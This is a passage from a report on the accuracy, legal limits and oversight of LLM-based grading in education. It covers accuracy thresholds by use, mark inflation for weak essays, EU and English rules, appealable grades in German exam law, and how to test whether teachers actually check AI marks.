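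| Use | Cost of a wrong grade | PRMSE needed |
|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | A student misjudges their own work | About 0.70 |
| Second check on human marks | An unneeded rereading, or a mistake that stays | Well above 0.70, or most warnings are false |
| First marker, with human review | A wrong mark if the reviewer misses it | Closer to 0.95 the less people reread |
| Sole marker | A wrong mark unless the student appeals | 0.95, with the group limits |

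Researchers disagree about whether LLM graders are accurate enough to give students feedback. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal exams, concludes that the evidence already supports this use. OPRAISE judges agreement on degree classes too low for any use in assessment, though many students already ask LLMs for feedback on their essays. A single wrong practice mark does little harm, but the errors follow a pattern. The models gave almost 12 marks more than people did to psychology essays that people had marked below 50, so a student close to failing could be told repeatedly that their work was fine. Giving comments without a mark would avoid much of that harm.

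When a model is used only as a second check, it never sets the mark, so poor agreement mainly wastes time. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes this arrangement for the GRE, where ETS compares its engine's score with the human one. Suppose a university rereads every essay on which the ensemble and the marker differ by ten marks or more. The ensemble's average error was 5.2 marks at Cambridge and 8.3 at Manchester Met, so if the gaps are roughly normal, the university would reread about 12% of the Cambridge essays and 34% of the Manchester Met ones. Because the models bunch their marks toward the middle, these would mostly be the best and worst essays, whether or not the first marker had made a mistake.

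Human reviewers can miss errors in a model's marking. Ofqual notes that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, particularly when most of what they check is correct. Nagl cites research in which graders shifted their marks towards a grade they had already seen. Having reviewers mark each answer before they see the model's grade is a much better safeguard, but then the model saves little time.

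Using automated grading without a human marker has the least support. The people OPRAISE consulted didn't endorse it, and ETS says it uses its engine alongside human ratings in the GRE and the TOEFL, whereas its practice-writing service is low-stakes.

### Rules in the European Union and England

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, but none of the duties described here sets a minimum QWK. According to Nagl, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, after a later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Providers must then document their systems, keep logs, and ensure accuracy and resistance to manipulation. A university that uses such a system must put competent people in charge of it, give them the authority to overrule it, and tell candidates about it. Candidates can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

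A system that only does preparatory work for a human evaluation may not count as high-risk. Nagl thinks a system that proposes grades is unlikely to qualify for this exception, because the proposed grade shapes the examiner's decision.

EU data protection law limits automated grading. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's highest court has ruled that a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. Grading could therefore break this rule even with a human examiner, if the examiner simply adopts the model's grades.

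In England, AI can't be the sole marker because Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking", a definition quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Ofqual's January 2026 paper adds that agreement with human marks alone can't establish validity, and that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications. It calls for evidence on each qualification, its students and its types of question. It is most positive about using AI for quality assurance, where people remain the markers.

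### Grades that students can challenge

Nagl's main objection to agreement as a test is that a grade is more than a prediction of what an examiner would give. In examination law, a grade applies a stated standard to an answer, and the examiner has to be able to justify it. German law, which Nagl uses as the main example, has several such requirements:

- Examiners must apply their standards equally to every script.
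- They must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model solution.
- They must not penalise an error again in later steps that follow from it.
- They must give the essential reasons for the grade, and reconsider it themselves if the candidate raises a substantiated objection.

A model can fail on any of these and still show high agreement. Suppose 3 of 100 candidates answer in an unusual but defensible way, and a model fails all three while grading everyone else correctly. Its exact agreement is 97%, but the three candidates have good grounds for appeal. Nagl found no study that had tested graders of legal answers with alternative solutions or follow-on errors. In the physics experiment described earlier, giving models a correct solution slightly increased the number of valid answers that every model rejected, which suggests the risk is real.

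Nagl's own evidence suggests that human grades often fail the same test. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the reliability of one professor's grades was only 0.58. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. That gap grows with the number of graders, and two graders picked at random would typically differ by only about 2 points. Nagl also cites studies in which grades varied with candidates' gender, the origin of their names and the legibility of their handwriting, which undermines the assumption that human errors are harmless noise.

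The reply works against anyone who thinks human marking is consistent, but it doesn't answer the point about appeals. An examiner who graded badly can reread the script, respond to the objection and change the grade. A model can also give reasons, but they may not explain its mark. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, gave a student 0 beside an explanation that listed credit worth 10 points. Nagl proposes that the model give a verdict and a quoted passage for each criterion, while an examiner reads every script and decides. That would make the standard easier to inspect than in much human grading, although a quotation shows only where the model found its evidence, not that the passage meets the criterion.

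### Whether people check the grades

These safeguards depend on what markers do in practice. *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, guidance from the English awarding body NCFE, makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and requires them to review the AI's output. But we can't tell from this rule how carefully a teacher with 90 scripts reads them once the marks are already filled in. Ofqual cites legal research suggesting that if a person approves an AI's decisions without properly checking them, the AI is still making those decisions.

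Exam boards mix scripts with known scores into a human marker's pile to see whether the marker's standard has drifted. A school could use a similar method to test how well its teachers check AI marks, by including a few deliberately wrong marks and counting how many the teachers correct.
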